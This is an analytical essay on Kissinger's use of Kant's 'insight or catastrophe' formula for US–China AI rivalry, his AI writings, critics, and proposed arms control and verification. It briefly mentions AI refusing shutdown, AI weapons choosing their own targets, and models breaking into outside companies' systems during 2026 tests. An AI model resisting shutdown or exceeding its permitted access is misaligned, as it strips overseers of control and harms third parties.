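# Kissinger, Kant and the US–China AI rivalry: peace by insight or by catastrophe

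## What Kissinger said in 2023 and what Kant wrote

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was a German-born American historian and diplomat. He taught at Harvard for about twenty years, then served as national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. In 1971 he made the secret trip to Beijing that opened relations between the United States and Communist China. In his last years he argued that nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) had given the two countries the means to destroy humanity, and that their leaders had a duty to come to terms before a disaster forced them to. He linked this argument to the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who had asked how states could end war altogether.

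### The interview with The Economist

Kissinger put the argument in Kantian terms a few weeks before his hundredth birthday. Journalists from The Economist interviewed him for more than eight hours over two days in late April 2023, and the magazine published the transcript, *A conversation with Henry Kissinger*, on 17 May. They began by telling him that the topic was how to avoid a third world war. Much of the transcript concerns Taiwan, Ukraine and American politics, and Kant comes up only in the last answer of the second day.

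An interviewer told Kissinger that the previous day's talk was like the last chapter of *Diplomacy*, his 1994 history of statecraft, rewritten for the present. Kissinger replied that Kant had said "peace would either occur through human understanding or some disaster". (The editors supplied Kant's name in square brackets.) He added that Kant "thought that it would occur through reason, but he could not guarantee it", and that this was "more or less" his own view. He then said that "it", presumably bringing about peace through reason, was the duty of today's leaders. He said they were at the beginning of the challenge and were not living up to it, but that he had seen leaders in his lifetime who could, and he thought it possible even in the United States.

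Kissinger mentioned neither AI nor China in that answer, but the rest of the conversation makes it safe to infer that he had both in mind. Earlier the same day he had said that war between powers like the United States and China had historically been inevitable, but that the present case was different "because of mutually assured destruction and artificial intelligence". Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. He concluded from this difference that the circumstances called for responsible leaders who would at least try to avoid conflict, a demand he repeated in the Kant answer. On the first day he had imagined an American president telling his Chinese counterpart that their countries were the greatest dangers to peace, since they could destroy humanity between them.

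Also on the first day, an interviewer observed that progress in history had often followed long and terrible conflicts. Kissinger answered "Exactly" and named the Thirty Years War, the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War. So he had two routes to peace in view. Leaders could reach it through reasoning and agreement before a disaster forced it on them (peace by insight), or states could accept it only after a war or other disaster left them no choice (peace by catastrophe).

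### Fifty years of one formula

Kissinger had been using this alternative for half a century, and had been reading Kant for even longer. He told the historian Andrew Roberts, in *Secrets of Statecraft with Andrew Roberts*, that he became interested in the philosophy of history in the US Army, when he was about nineteen. Fritz Kraemer, a German conservative serving in the same army, advised him to read Oswald Spengler, who had described civilisations as growing and dying like organisms. At Harvard he wrote an undergraduate thesis on the subject, "The Meaning of History: Reflections on Spengler, Toynbee and Kant" (1950), which is 388 pages long according to the Kirk Center's *Kissinger 1923–1968*. Its main question was how much room historical forces leave for human choice. Spengler left very little room and Kant left more, but the young Kissinger thought that Kant, in trying to prove that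 peace was possible, had mistakenly made it look necessary, and that nobody has a moral reason to work for a peace that must come anyway.

In September 1973, within days of becoming secretary of state, Kissinger cited Kant in an address to a plenary session of the United Nations General Assembly, according to the State Department's *Foundations of Foreign Policy, 1973–1976*. He said Kant had predicted that perpetual peace would come either from humanity's moral aspirations or from physical necessity. He argued that what had once seemed utopian would soon have no alternative, and that the only question was whether the world of the UN Charter would arrive through vision or through a catastrophe invited by short-sightedness. He returned to the theme in the same hall a year later. The State Department's *84. Editorial Note* gives the title of that speech as "An Age of Interdependence: Common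 Disaster or Community".

The phrase "human insight" comes from the second-to-last paragraph of the epilogue of Kissinger's *On China* (2011), not from the interview. He writes there that for Kant perpetual peace would eventually come in one of two ways, "by human insight or by conflicts and catastrophes" so great that humanity had no other choice. "We are at such a juncture", he adds. An extract from the book that circulated that May as *Rival Visions of U.S-China Relations* ends on those words. The epilogue is about how to avoid repeating 1914. Kissinger suggests that all the statesmen who took Europe to war that year would have drawn back if they could have foreseen the world of 1918. The new weapon he worries about in the epilogue is a North Korean bomb, which might lead to the spread of nuclear weapons, and AI plays no part in the discussion.

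Between 1973 and 2023, the rival in Kissinger's argument changed from the Soviet Union to China, and the danger grew from nuclear weapons to nuclear weapons joined with AI. He still argued that there are two roads to peace and that leaders must choose between them now. But his account of Kant became more cautious. In 1973 he presented Kant as predicting perpetual peace, and in 2011 as holding that it "would eventually come". In 2023 he dropped the word "perpetual" and said that Kant could not guarantee the better road, which is closer to the complaint he had made as a student.

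Kissinger called the choice urgent in 1973 and again in 2011, but neither perpetual peace nor a great catastrophe came in the decades between. Instead, there was an uneasy rivalry under nuclear deterrence, followed by the Soviet collapse. He partly conceded this to The Economist, calling the avoidance of nuclear war for 75 years an important achievement that nobody had ever explicitly negotiated. A long armed truce is therefore a third possibility, which the formula leaves out. Kissinger would have to answer that such a truce cannot last, and in 2023 he based that claim largely on AI.

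### Kant's two essays

Two of Kant's essays on war and peace matter here. The earlier, *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), is a short piece in nine numbered propositions. Kant begins by observing that each marriage, birth or death depends on free decisions or chance, yet the annual tables of large countries show that together they follow stable laws. He hopes that history as a whole might show a similar regularity, a slow development of human capacities that no individual intends. He thinks antagonism drives this development, because people need one another's company but also resist it, and this tension leads them first to develop their talents and then to submit to common laws.

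The Seventh Proposition applies the same reasoning to states. Kant argues that no state can perfect its constitution while it lives in lawless relations with its neighbours, because constant preparation for war uses up its resources. The quarrelsomeness that once pushed individuals into civil society also pushes states towards order. Wars, arming for wars and the hardship that arming causes even in peacetime lead them to make imperfect attempts at it. Eventually, after devastation, upheaval and the exhaustion of their powers, they take a step "which reason could have suggested to them even without so many sad experiences" (translation quoted in the Global Governance Forum's *Immanuel Kant*). They leave the lawless condition and enter a federation in which even the smallest state gets its security from a united power and common law.

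This is the closest Kant comes to Kissinger's alternative. Reason and devastation lead to the same outcome, but devastation does more harm along the way. In the same proposition, Kant also considers whether human discord might instead end in a barbarous devastation that wipes out civilisation and all its progress. He sets this possibility aside because he thinks it would be odd to find purpose in every part of nature but none in the whole, an argument few readers today would find sufficiently reassuring.

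The second essay, *Perpetual Peace* (1795), takes its title from a Dutch innkeeper's sign, which jokingly put the words under a picture of a burial ground. Kant wrote the essay in the form of a treaty, with six preliminary articles that states could begin to observe at once and three "definitive" articles that would make peace last. He uses "perpetual peace" to mean a lasting legal order among states that ends war itself. If the parties to a treaty secretly keep back a grievance to fight over later, he considers it only a truce.

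Kant's first definitive article requires every state to have a republican constitution, by which he means representative government under law, with the power to make laws separate from the power to carry them out. He distinguishes this from democracy, which he understands as direct rule by the whole people and considers a form of despotism. His reason is that citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, because they would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. A ruler who owns the state can go to war for trivial reasons, since he gives up none of his banquets or hunts by doing so.

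The second article founds the law of nations on a federation of free states. Kant wants a league that seeks to end all wars, whereas a peace treaty ends only one. The league has no sovereign above its members and no power to coerce them. He calls it a substitute for a world republic, because states will not accept one. The third article limits the law of world citizenship to hospitality, a stranger's right not to be treated with hostility on arriving in another country. Air University's *Kant in the Age of Thucydides* corrects the common belief that this article is about free trade. Kant had European conquest in mind, and he praises China and Japan for restricting the entry of Europeans after seeing how they behaved.

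Kant explains why states can be expected to do this in a supplement on what he calls the guarantee of perpetual peace. He argues that nature provides the guarantee by working through human selfishness. War, or the threat of it, forces a people to form a state to defend itself. Even a nation of devils could establish a good state, provided they were intelligent, by arranging their institutions so that their selfish aims checked one another. Differences of language and religion keep states from merging into one universal monarchy, which Kant thought would decay into a soulless despotism and then into anarchy. These differences also cause hatred and supply pretexts for war, but he expects them to lead, as culture advances, to a peace that rests on a balance among vigorous competitors. He also expects commerce to promote peace, because the spirit of trade cannot coexist with war and sooner or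 later takes hold of every nation.

Kant qualifies this "guarantee" at the end of the supplement. The mechanism does not allow anyone to predict when perpetual peace will come, or to prove in theory that it will, but it makes the goal credible enough that people have a duty to work for it.

Kant returns to the image of the burial ground in the sixth preliminary article, which forbids states at war to use means such as assassination, poisoning and incitement to treason, because these destroy the trust that any later peace would need. He argues that a war fought this way tends towards extermination. If it destroyed both sides, and all justice with them, perpetual peace would exist only in the vast graveyard of the human race. He concludes that such a war, and the means that lead to it, must be absolutely forbidden.

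### What the paraphrase keeps and drops

Kissinger kept the part of Kant that concerns duty under uncertainty and represented it accurately. His remark that Kant "could not guarantee" peace through reason is consistent with Kant's supplement on the guarantee of peace, because that guarantee supports a duty to pursue peace but does not predict it. Kissinger likewise went on to describe the task as the duty of present leaders.

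Kissinger was less accurate in saying that Kant thought peace would come through reason. In both essays, war, fear, expense and the desire for profit push states toward peace. Reason could show people the goal and spare them much of the suffering on the way, but Kant did not expect states to follow it early. He also separated insight from catastrophe less sharply than Kissinger did, because he thought states come to see what reason recommends through bad experience. *On China* somewhat confusingly attributes the choice between the two to *Perpetual Peace*, when the Seventh Proposition of the 1784 essay fits it much better. In *Perpetual Peace*, the later essay, nobody learns anything from the greatest catastrophe, the war of extermination. Kissinger's formula omits this third outcome, although elsewhere in the interview he told The Economist that "we may well wind up destroying ourselves".

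Kant held that perpetual peace needs republics at home and a federation abroad. Kissinger's largest omission is that he asked for neither. He said that he preferred democracy, having lived under a totalitarian system, but that he differed with people who "make the military issue in terms of democracy against authoritarianism", because that framing distracts from the analysis of strategic dangers. In *On China* he had already judged that an American attempt to build a bloc of democratic states against China was unlikely to succeed, partly because most of China's neighbours depend on trade with it. The closest he came to a federation was the "Pacific Community" he proposed in that book, a region to which the United States, China and other states would all belong, however they governed themselves.

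Kant is somewhat closer to Kissinger than this suggests. His fifth preliminary article forbids any state to interfere by force in the constitution of another, so he too would have opposed forcing China to become a republic. Readers also disagree about which states may join his federation. *Kant in the Age of Thucydides* takes the second definitive article to presume the first, which would limit membership to republics and exclude a one-party state. Others take "free states" to mean independent states, which would let China join now and reform later or not at all. But no reading removes the first article. The citizens' power to refuse a war is Kant's main reason for thinking that peace among republics would hold, and anyone who drops it needs another reason to expect peace to last.

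Kissinger emphasized equilibrium, a distribution of power in which no state can safely attack or dominate the others. It was the subject of his first book, on the settlement after the Napoleonic Wars, and he had learned from that period that a balance of forces needs some shared sense of legitimacy to keep it stable. He told the interviewers that the nineteenth-century system worked because states fought over their relative position, not their existence. He likewise described the American task towards China as a duty to maintain the equilibrium and provide for a peaceful world.

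Kant gave a balance of forces some credit, as the passage on vigorous competitors shows, but he did not trust it to stand without law. In a 1793 essay, he compared the European balance of power to a house in a story by Swift, built so perfectly according to the laws of equilibrium that it fell down when a sparrow landed on it. By Kant's standard, what Kissinger wanted for the United States and China is a well-managed truce. *The Unrealistic Realist*, the New Republic's review of *On China*, likewise reads Kissinger as believing that states cannot achieve perpetual peace and can hope at most for stability through self-restraint.

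### Was Kissinger a Kantian?

The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Kissinger chose as his biographer, thinks the usual picture of Kissinger as a realist is wrong. A realist here is someone who explains and conducts foreign policy by national interest and power. Ferguson subtitled the first volume of the biography (2015) *The Idealist*, and summarised his case in *The Meaning of Kissinger* in Foreign Affairs. According to a Hoover Institution article, he means that Kissinger was an idealist in the philosophical sense, who ranked thought and perception above supposedly objective realities and denied that necessity governs human affairs. Ferguson does not mean that Kissinger shared President Woodrow Wilson's faith in international courts and assemblies. *Regarding Henry*, in the Claremont Review of Books, adds that the label does not imply Kissinger believed perpetual peace was inevitable.

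The evidence for this reading comes mostly from early in Kissinger's career. According to Open Magazine's *Henry Kissinger*, Ferguson finds in the Harvard thesis a qualified acceptance of Kant's idea that history has a hidden tendency towards a peaceful order under law. In a 1957 interview, Kissinger noted that the British politicians who appeased Hitler had considered themselves tough realists. For the later decades, Ferguson relies on Kissinger's citations of Kant. He told Zhao (2024), for *The life and times of Dr K the conciliator*, that Kissinger "kept referring to Kant" as a signal that he was not a realist, "but the world didn't want to listen".

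Several reviewers were also unconvinced by Ferguson's biography. Jonathan Kirshner, in Boston Review's *Kissinger, 1923–1968*, dismissed it as cheerleading for the man who had commissioned it. The critic Michael O'Donnell criticized its subtitle and was unimpressed by the lofty Kissinger sayings that Ferguson cites to support it. The National Interest's *The Case for Kissinger* is friendly to Kissinger but still preferred Barry Gewen's *The Inevitability of Tragedy*, which places him among thinkers shaped by the rise of totalitarianism.

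Some of this criticism concerns a biographer's closeness to his subject and does not refute the philosophical claim. The better objection is that the claim, even if true, settles little, because a statesman can believe that people are free and that history has no fixed course, and still use that freedom to balance one power against another. Kissinger's last long interview supports this. Asked whether the world today should be more realist, he said no. Yet when he explained to The Economist why he and Nixon had turned to Beijing during the Sino-Soviet border conflict, he said that "great power principles" required them to support the weaker side against the stronger, which nothing in Kant's definitive articles would have led him to do.

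## Why Kissinger thought AI made the rivalry more dangerous

Kissinger was 93 when he began to study AI, which in his view threatened the long nuclear truce. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, persuaded him to attend a lecture on AI at the Bilderberg conference, a private annual meeting of European and American leaders. Kissinger nearly skipped the lecture, which described a program that was teaching itself the board game Go. He began to wonder what would become of history once machines acquired knowledge in ways people could not follow. The two men told TIME in *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* that Schmidt then set up seminars of four or five people every few weeks, and that they later brought in Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT, to help write down the results.

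### How the argument developed, 2018 to 2024

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), which he wrote alone for The Atlantic, Kissinger worried mainly about human understanding. He feared that AI would misread its instructions, change how people think, and reach correct conclusions that nobody could explain. Because such systems learn faster than people, he also expected them "to make mistakes faster and of greater magnitude than humans do". He said little about war or China, though he noted that other countries had made AI a national project and the United States had not.

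He turned to strategy a year later in *The Metamorphosis* (2019), written with Schmidt and Huttenlocher. Arms control, meaning limits that rivals agree on or tacitly observe, had relied on disclosure. The three argued that AI would discourage it. If a state's AI devises a new weapon or tactic in simulation, the state benefits from its rival's ignorance and loses that advantage by revealing the discovery in negotiations. Both sides therefore have reason to hide what they have, which could lead to "absolute insecurity". *The Metamorphosis* asked whether fear of the unknown would tempt states to strike first, but did not answer.

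Their book *The Age of AI* (2021) took up the problem of measurement, asking when a lead in AI stops making any practical difference and how much being behind would matter in a crisis in which each side used everything it had. It also warned of a "drive toward automaticity", the pressure to let machines act before people have decided. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, quotes the book's argument about security at length in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. In a review for the US Army War College, Glenn (2023) thought the book offered little new to readers who knew AI well, but that its implications for national security deserved attention.

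After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same three authors wrote *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (2023) for The Wall Street Journal. They claimed that generative AI systems have "capabilities that remain undisclosed even to their inventors". This made the problem of secrecy worse, because a state that does not know everything its own system can do cannot fully disclose it to a rival, even if it wants to. They also expected people to trust fluent machine answers too readily, and a few superpowers to control the strongest machines. Near the end they wrote that global harmonization would come "either by perception or by catastrophe", crediting the idea to Kant. Kissinger had therefore already applied Kant's idea to AI two months before he spoke to The Economist.

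*Genesis* (2024), which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out a year after his death. The Washington Times (2024) reported that his co-authors finished it without him, so some sentences may not be his. The three are also credited with *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay from the same season. The essay concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intelligent than any human, and what it calls an existential security dilemma. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, and they respond in kind. The first state to build a superintelligence might try to stop others from getting one, perhaps by sabotaging rival laboratories as the Stuxnet worm had sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Its rivals would expect this, and leaders would then put "speed and secrecy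 over safety" for fear that there was "no such thing as second place". Schmidt later helped turn the threat of sabotage into a proposal for deterrence (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

Kissinger gave different answers about whether AI has aims of its own. In 2018 he wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives". A year later he and his co-authors denied that it had independently developed intent or goals. In 2023 he told The Economist that "the machines can refuse to be shut off", an idea he attributed to scientists who, he said, knew more than he did. Most of his case about China and the United States does not depend on the answer, because a weapon that is fast and hard to understand can start a war even if it has no aims of its own.

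### The steps from AI to war

Equilibrium, in Kissinger's sense, requires each state to estimate how strong the others are. A government has less reason to fear an attack if it knows its rival cannot win, and less reason to launch one if it knows it cannot win itself. Kissinger valued the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s partly because they taught each side about the other's weapons and thinking, but the talks were never easy. He told The Economist about a negotiation at which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, brought in his minister of production. When Kissinger began to describe the weapons' capabilities, the minister became so agitated that his colleagues took him out of the room. When they brought him back, he had a second fit, and the discussion could go no further. Soviet missiles could carry heavier loads and American missiles were more accurate, so hawks could always find a measure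 by which their own country was behind, but both sides could at least count missiles.

AI capability is much harder to count. The 2024 Foreign Affairs essay points out that developers train the largest models on networks cut off from the internet, that a larger model does not always beat many smaller ones, and that one sudden breakthrough could reverse everyone's position. Kissinger's favourite illustration was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and within a day was beating the best existing chess software with moves that experts found counterintuitive. He assumed that similar surprises would come in other fields. War is a harder case than he allowed, because chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, whereas nobody can rehearse an invasion of Taiwan millions of times against a real opponent. But his argument requires only that a general cannot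 rule out such a surprise.

Kissinger told CBS in May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), that the speed of AI would make it "problematical in crisis situations". He had explained to TIME that an attacker's system may act faster than a human brain can analyse, which gives the defender an incentive to automate the response. But an automated system may act on a judgment the defender would not have made. When one side automates as a precaution, it also gives the other a reason to automate further.

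Automation also weakens control over what gets attacked. Kissinger imagined telling an AI weapon to hit one target and having it decide that another met the criteria better. In *The Push for Peace*, a December 2022 Spectator essay on Ukraine, he wrote that weapons able to define and target threats for themselves were "in a position to start their own war". He accepted that military doctrine keeps a human in the chain of decision, but told The Economist that this "is not always possible in practice".

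This undermines the method Kissinger had used in office. In a crisis, he said, the Nixon administration escalated very quickly, so that the two sides would not slide by small steps into a catastrophe neither expected. He added that this had worked because the United States was stronger than Russia, and that he did not recommend it. A government that cannot tell whether it is stronger would be gambling if it did the same. It will probably look for safety in superiority, although nobody can define the term. "What do you mean by superiority?" Kissinger asked his interviewers. "How do you use it operationally?"

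### The comparison with 1914

Kissinger called the position of China and the United States "the classic pre-World War One situation", in which neither side has much room for concession and any disturbance of the equilibrium can be catastrophic. He drew several lessons from that war. The powers had timed their mobilisation plans so tightly that none dared stop once the others had begun. They misunderstood how new technology had changed their armies, and expected the war to end in six months. By 1916 Britain, France and Germany were privately exploring a compromise, but no leader could explain to the public why so many had died for a compromise, and the battles of Verdun and the Somme went ahead.

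The mobilisation lesson fits AI best, because software that must fire first or lose resembles a railway timetable that nobody can interrupt. The comparison is less helpful on secrecy, because the general staffs of 1914 knew a good deal about one another's numbers and railways, and this did not prevent war. Germany's leaders were afraid partly because they could see Russia growing stronger. Historians also disagree about whether Europe's leaders sleepwalked into the war, as Christopher Clark argued and Kissinger accepted, or whether some of them, above all in Berlin, knowingly ran the risk. If they did, 1914 is a warning about ambition more than about machinery. The largest difference is that no government in 1914 expected that its capital could be destroyed within an hour.

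### A crisis over Taiwan

Kissinger gave Taiwan as an example of a place where neither side can easily give way. Every Chinese leader has claimed the island, and the United States cannot abandon it without weakening its position elsewhere. Suppose Chinese coastguard ships start to inspect cargo vessels bound for Taiwan, and an American fleet moves closer. Radar stations on the Chinese coast then begin to fail. The cause might be a software fault, American spying, or the start of an attack meant to blind China's defences. American officers know that China has an AI system for directing drones against ships, but have no idea how good it is.

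This ignorance matters because it can make striking first look like the better choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American commander expects a loss of 100 units if a surprise attack destroys the fleet and 30 if the United States strikes first. If the chance of a surprise attack is p, the average loss from waiting is 100 × p, so waiting is better as long as p is below 30 per cent. With good intelligence, the commander might put p at 5 per cent and wait, but with poor intelligence, 10 and 50 per cent are equally defensible, and a cautious adviser will argue for 50. The Chinese commander is making the same calculation, and each knows that the other is afraid, which is a further reason to raise p.

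A war could begin without either commander choosing it. If both allowed their defences to fire automatically on approaching drones, a drone that strayed off course could set off an exchange of fire lasting several minutes before any senior official heard about it.

The example works only if striking first does the attacker fairly little harm. If a first strike might bring nuclear retaliation, the loss is far above 30, and waiting is better even when p is high. American and Soviet cities were already vulnerable during the Cold War, and under MAD that vulnerability restrained both governments. Kissinger's remark that "every adversary is 100 percent vulnerable" obscures this. He meant that geography and poor accuracy had always spared part of an enemy, and no longer would. AI would upset the arrangement if it let one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, or made a leader believe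 that it could. Kissinger and Allison asked in *The Path to AI Arms Control* whether AI could erode nuclear deterrents, and the Modern War Institute at West Point has warned that the two dangers may become entangled as AI enters nuclear command systems. Until one of these things happens, Kissinger's argument is more convincing as a case for expecting a limited war at sea than the end of humanity, though a limited war between nuclear powers could escalate.

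### Does AI make rivals harder to read?

AI might also make rivals easier to assess, because it can search satellite images and intercepted signals far faster than human analysts. Valerie Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, thinks the current emphasis on disinformation is misleading and that AI will leave decision-makers better served in the end. The best reply on Kissinger's behalf is that a satellite that can locate a ship still cannot show how well the ship's software works.

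Chinese companies have also published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of many strong models, so anyone in Washington can download and test them. These models are only some months behind the best American ones. Neither government can test the other's military systems this way, or models that a laboratory keeps for its own use. In the 2024 essay, Kissinger and his co-authors describe how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that the Americans had stopped publishing papers on fission, and worked out that they were building an atomic bomb. They tell the story as a precedent for scientific secrecy, but it also shows how hard it is to hide a large programme. Rivals can usually discover that a project exists, but they have much more trouble finding out how good it is, which is the question the Taiwan example depends on.

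### Whose interests the argument serves

Meredith Whittaker, then director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, reviewed *The Age of AI* in The American Prospect (2021). They argued that the book presents AI as superhuman and inevitable, when it was a set of brittle, biased, data-hungry techniques controlled by a few large companies. They pointed out that most of the book's examples came from Google or from companies it had bought. Schmidt had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in March 2021 recommended $40 billion of federal investment and warned that China might otherwise eclipse the United States. Whittaker and Suchman thought the book served the same agenda by making the technology companies look too important to regulate or break up.

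They extended the charge to Kissinger. Schmidt had modelled a new lobbying organisation on a project Kissinger ran for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s. That project had called for a large increase in military spending, on the grounds that the alternative was destruction by the Soviet Union. They thought Schmidt was trying to repeat the project with China as the enemy.

Their account of what AI could do is out of date. In 2021 they wrote that the book's AI bore "no resemblance" to any system then in development, and in 2023 Gizmodo was still mocking Kissinger for taking seriously a chatbot that failed at elementary arithmetic. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The complaint about mystification persists, however, and Tarnoff (2026), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, calls AI "both a technology and a theology".

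The charge of self-interest is stronger, and it should make readers suspicious of one premise. In 2019 and again in 2021, Kissinger and his co-authors declared that any attempt to halt AI would hand the future to people with more courage. They gave little argument for this claim, which rules out the option that would hurt Schmidt's industry most. But Schmidt's investments do not show that their account of the crisis is wrong. Kissinger's argument also does not depend on superhuman machines. A brittle system that mistakes a fishing boat for a missile launcher is more likely to start an accidental war than a reliable one, so Whittaker and Suchman's description of AI, if true of military systems, would support his fears about automated targeting.

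### Talk of a race

Other critics object to the idea of a race between two nations. If American officials keep saying that China is racing to dominate AI, Chinese officials have reason to speed up, and the Americans can then point to Chinese efforts as proof. Companies can use the same talk to resist regulation. In a 2025 paper on AI race rhetoric, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that such language helps create the race. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, also cautioned against applying the arms race analogy to AI in an interview with the Carnegie Council.

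Kissinger was on both sides of this dispute. He told The Economist he worried that each country had "convinced themselves that the other represents a strategic danger", but added that each really was one. He resisted the demand for superiority, and in the 2024 essay he and his co-authors wrote that any advantage in AI, as people ordinarily calculate it, might be illusory. Yet in May 2023, according to Fortune, Schmidt warned that the United States was only "slightly ahead" of China. That warning seems to assume that a lead in AI can be measured, which the essay put in doubt.

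Kissinger's best answer to these critics is that if Washington stopped talking about a race tomorrow, it would still not know how good China's military AI was. The critics are right, however, that his chain relies partly on fear. In the Taiwan example, p depends on what each commander believes about the other, and years of speeches about a race to dominate the world will raise p.

Chinese experts reportedly tend to compare AI with nuclear power more than with nuclear weapons. They see AI as a general source of wealth that every country has a right to develop, and accidents as its main danger, which common safety standards can reduce. To them, an American attempt to hold back China's AI looks like an attempt to keep China poor. Kissinger had some sympathy with this complaint, and described the traditional hawks as wanting to give China no opportunity to develop itself. The comparison is sound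 for most uses of AI, but it also points to a military risk, because the equipment that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Inspectors can monitor a uranium plant much more easily than a piece of software. Kissinger observed that the people who built language models had set out to make office machinery, but models that write office software can also find flaws in an enemy's software.

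### The five-year forecast

When The Economist asked how much time was left, Kissinger said that AI would become "more and more dangerous when combined with the other factors, within five years", that is, by 2028. He did not predict a war, and "more dangerous" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

The technological half of Kissinger's argument has held up well as of December 2026. AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks with little human help, which makes the fear of a sudden blinding attack more realistic than it was in 2023. His forecast of how many large models there would be was less accurate. He thought there could be perhaps ten of the largest models worldwide, because each cost a billion dollars to build, and he expected states to monopolise them. Training at the frontier is still expensive, but free Chinese models have spread strong AI much more widely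 than he expected. He and his co-authors had, however, predicted in the February 2023 essay that power would spread once older models became cheap.

Public incidents offer only indirect support for Kissinger's warning about machines that refuse to be shut off. According to Anthropic, its models that broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026 were recklessly pursuing their assigned tasks, and none was trying to stay switched on.

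The absence of war between China and the United States is weak evidence against Kissinger's view, because the yearly risk of war could rise from one per cent to five and peace would still be the most likely outcome through 2028. A serious crisis in which both countries relied on AI would be better evidence, but they have not yet had one.

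## Peace by insight: the talks Kissinger proposed and what has come of them

Kissinger wanted the two governments to start talking before a crisis tested their AI. In 2023 he explained how, first in the spring interview and then in an essay published in October, a few weeks before he died.

### The plan for the two presidents

The plan Kissinger described to The Economist begins with a private conversation between the American and Chinese presidents. The American president would skip the usual list of grievances, which both men already know, and start with the danger their two countries pose to humanity. He would then propose that they agree to try to avoid a war. Kissinger said nobody had ever formally made that decision.

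Each president would next appoint a small group of advisers, who would have quick access to their counterparts and meet at short, regular intervals. Kissinger thought three Americans would be enough. He named William Burns, then director of the CIA, and wanted an academic and "one great technical guy", perhaps Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The presidents would meet once or preferably twice a year to review the advisers' work.

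On Taiwan, both sides would keep their basic positions but lower their rhetoric without announcing it. Washington would discourage proposals that imply there are two Chinas, and Beijing would make fewer threats. On technology, Kissinger wanted "baby steps towards arms control", in which each side showed the other "controllable material about new capabilities". He presumably meant information that a government could release without giving the capability away.

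Kissinger himself raised the main objection, that the Chinese would learn far more from such exchanges than they revealed. He answered that the plan might fail, so the United States had to stay strong enough to survive its failure, but that the alternative was worse. This answer works better for Taiwan than for AI, because a president who has softened his language on Taiwan can harden it again the next day, but nobody can take back a technical secret once it is shared.

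### The lessons of nuclear history

In the October essay, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison supported the plan with historical precedents and proposed steps for carrying it out. Their main lesson from the Cold War was that rivals can limit a weapon while still racing to build it. Kissinger and Allison pointed out that Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from other states and from terrorists, so the two governments discussed how each guarded its arsenal. The governments also tacitly agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they stopped testing in the atmosphere. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty they even limited their defences, to make either side less likely to feel it had to strike first.

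Kissinger and Allison conceded that AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways. Private companies lead its development, and as they compete, they are certain to give national interests too little weight. AI is digital, so observers cannot count it the way they count missiles. It also spreads too fast for negotiations that last decades. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before each country had built AI into its security system.

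They rejected more radical proposals, including a six-month pause, a complete ban and control by a global body. These reminded them of the 1946 American plan to hand all atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, which the Soviet Union refused. They argued that such schemes require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power has ever forgone a new technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

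That claim is too strong. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, while Kissinger was his national security adviser and the Soviet Union was still making them. The decision was easier because the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Moscow signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly enlarged its programme. The case shows that a great power can give up a dangerous technology, but might regret it if nobody can check on its rival. A pause that both governments could check would limit their sovereignty no more than the missile defence treaty that Kissinger and Allison admired.

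Their own programme was more modest. In the United States, a bipartisan commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies would propose mandatory safeguards, such as tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would discuss AI face to face, perhaps right after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he judged the risks and what his country was doing about them. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise both men, much like Track II dialogues, in which private experts and former officials talk without government authority. Formal negotiations would come later, first among the countries with advanced AI, and would aim to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material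 but does not own it.

### Counting launchers and counting chips

An agreement that goes beyond talk needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping it. The first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972, counted launchers because satellites could photograph them, and a missile silo takes months to build and stays where it is. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

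Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, which mattered more than the number of silos. Negotiators of the 1979 treaty therefore agreed on a counting rule based on what they could observe. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several.

An AI model is a file of numbers that an engineer can copy to another building in less time than it takes to drive there, and the copy works as well as the original. Photographs can't show what the model can do. A government that let its rival test a military model would reveal most of what it wanted to protect, and it could retrain the model after the inspectors left.

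The usual reply is that inspectors can count the hardware, much as they once counted missile silos. Suppose the two countries agreed to report every training run that needs more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common AI chip of the early 2020s performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of that size takes about a month with 100,000 chips, more than nine months with 10,000, and about eight years with 1,000. A government that wanted to cheat quickly would therefore need a very large number of chips running at once. A building with 100,000 of them would be hard to hide, because they draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much power as a small city.

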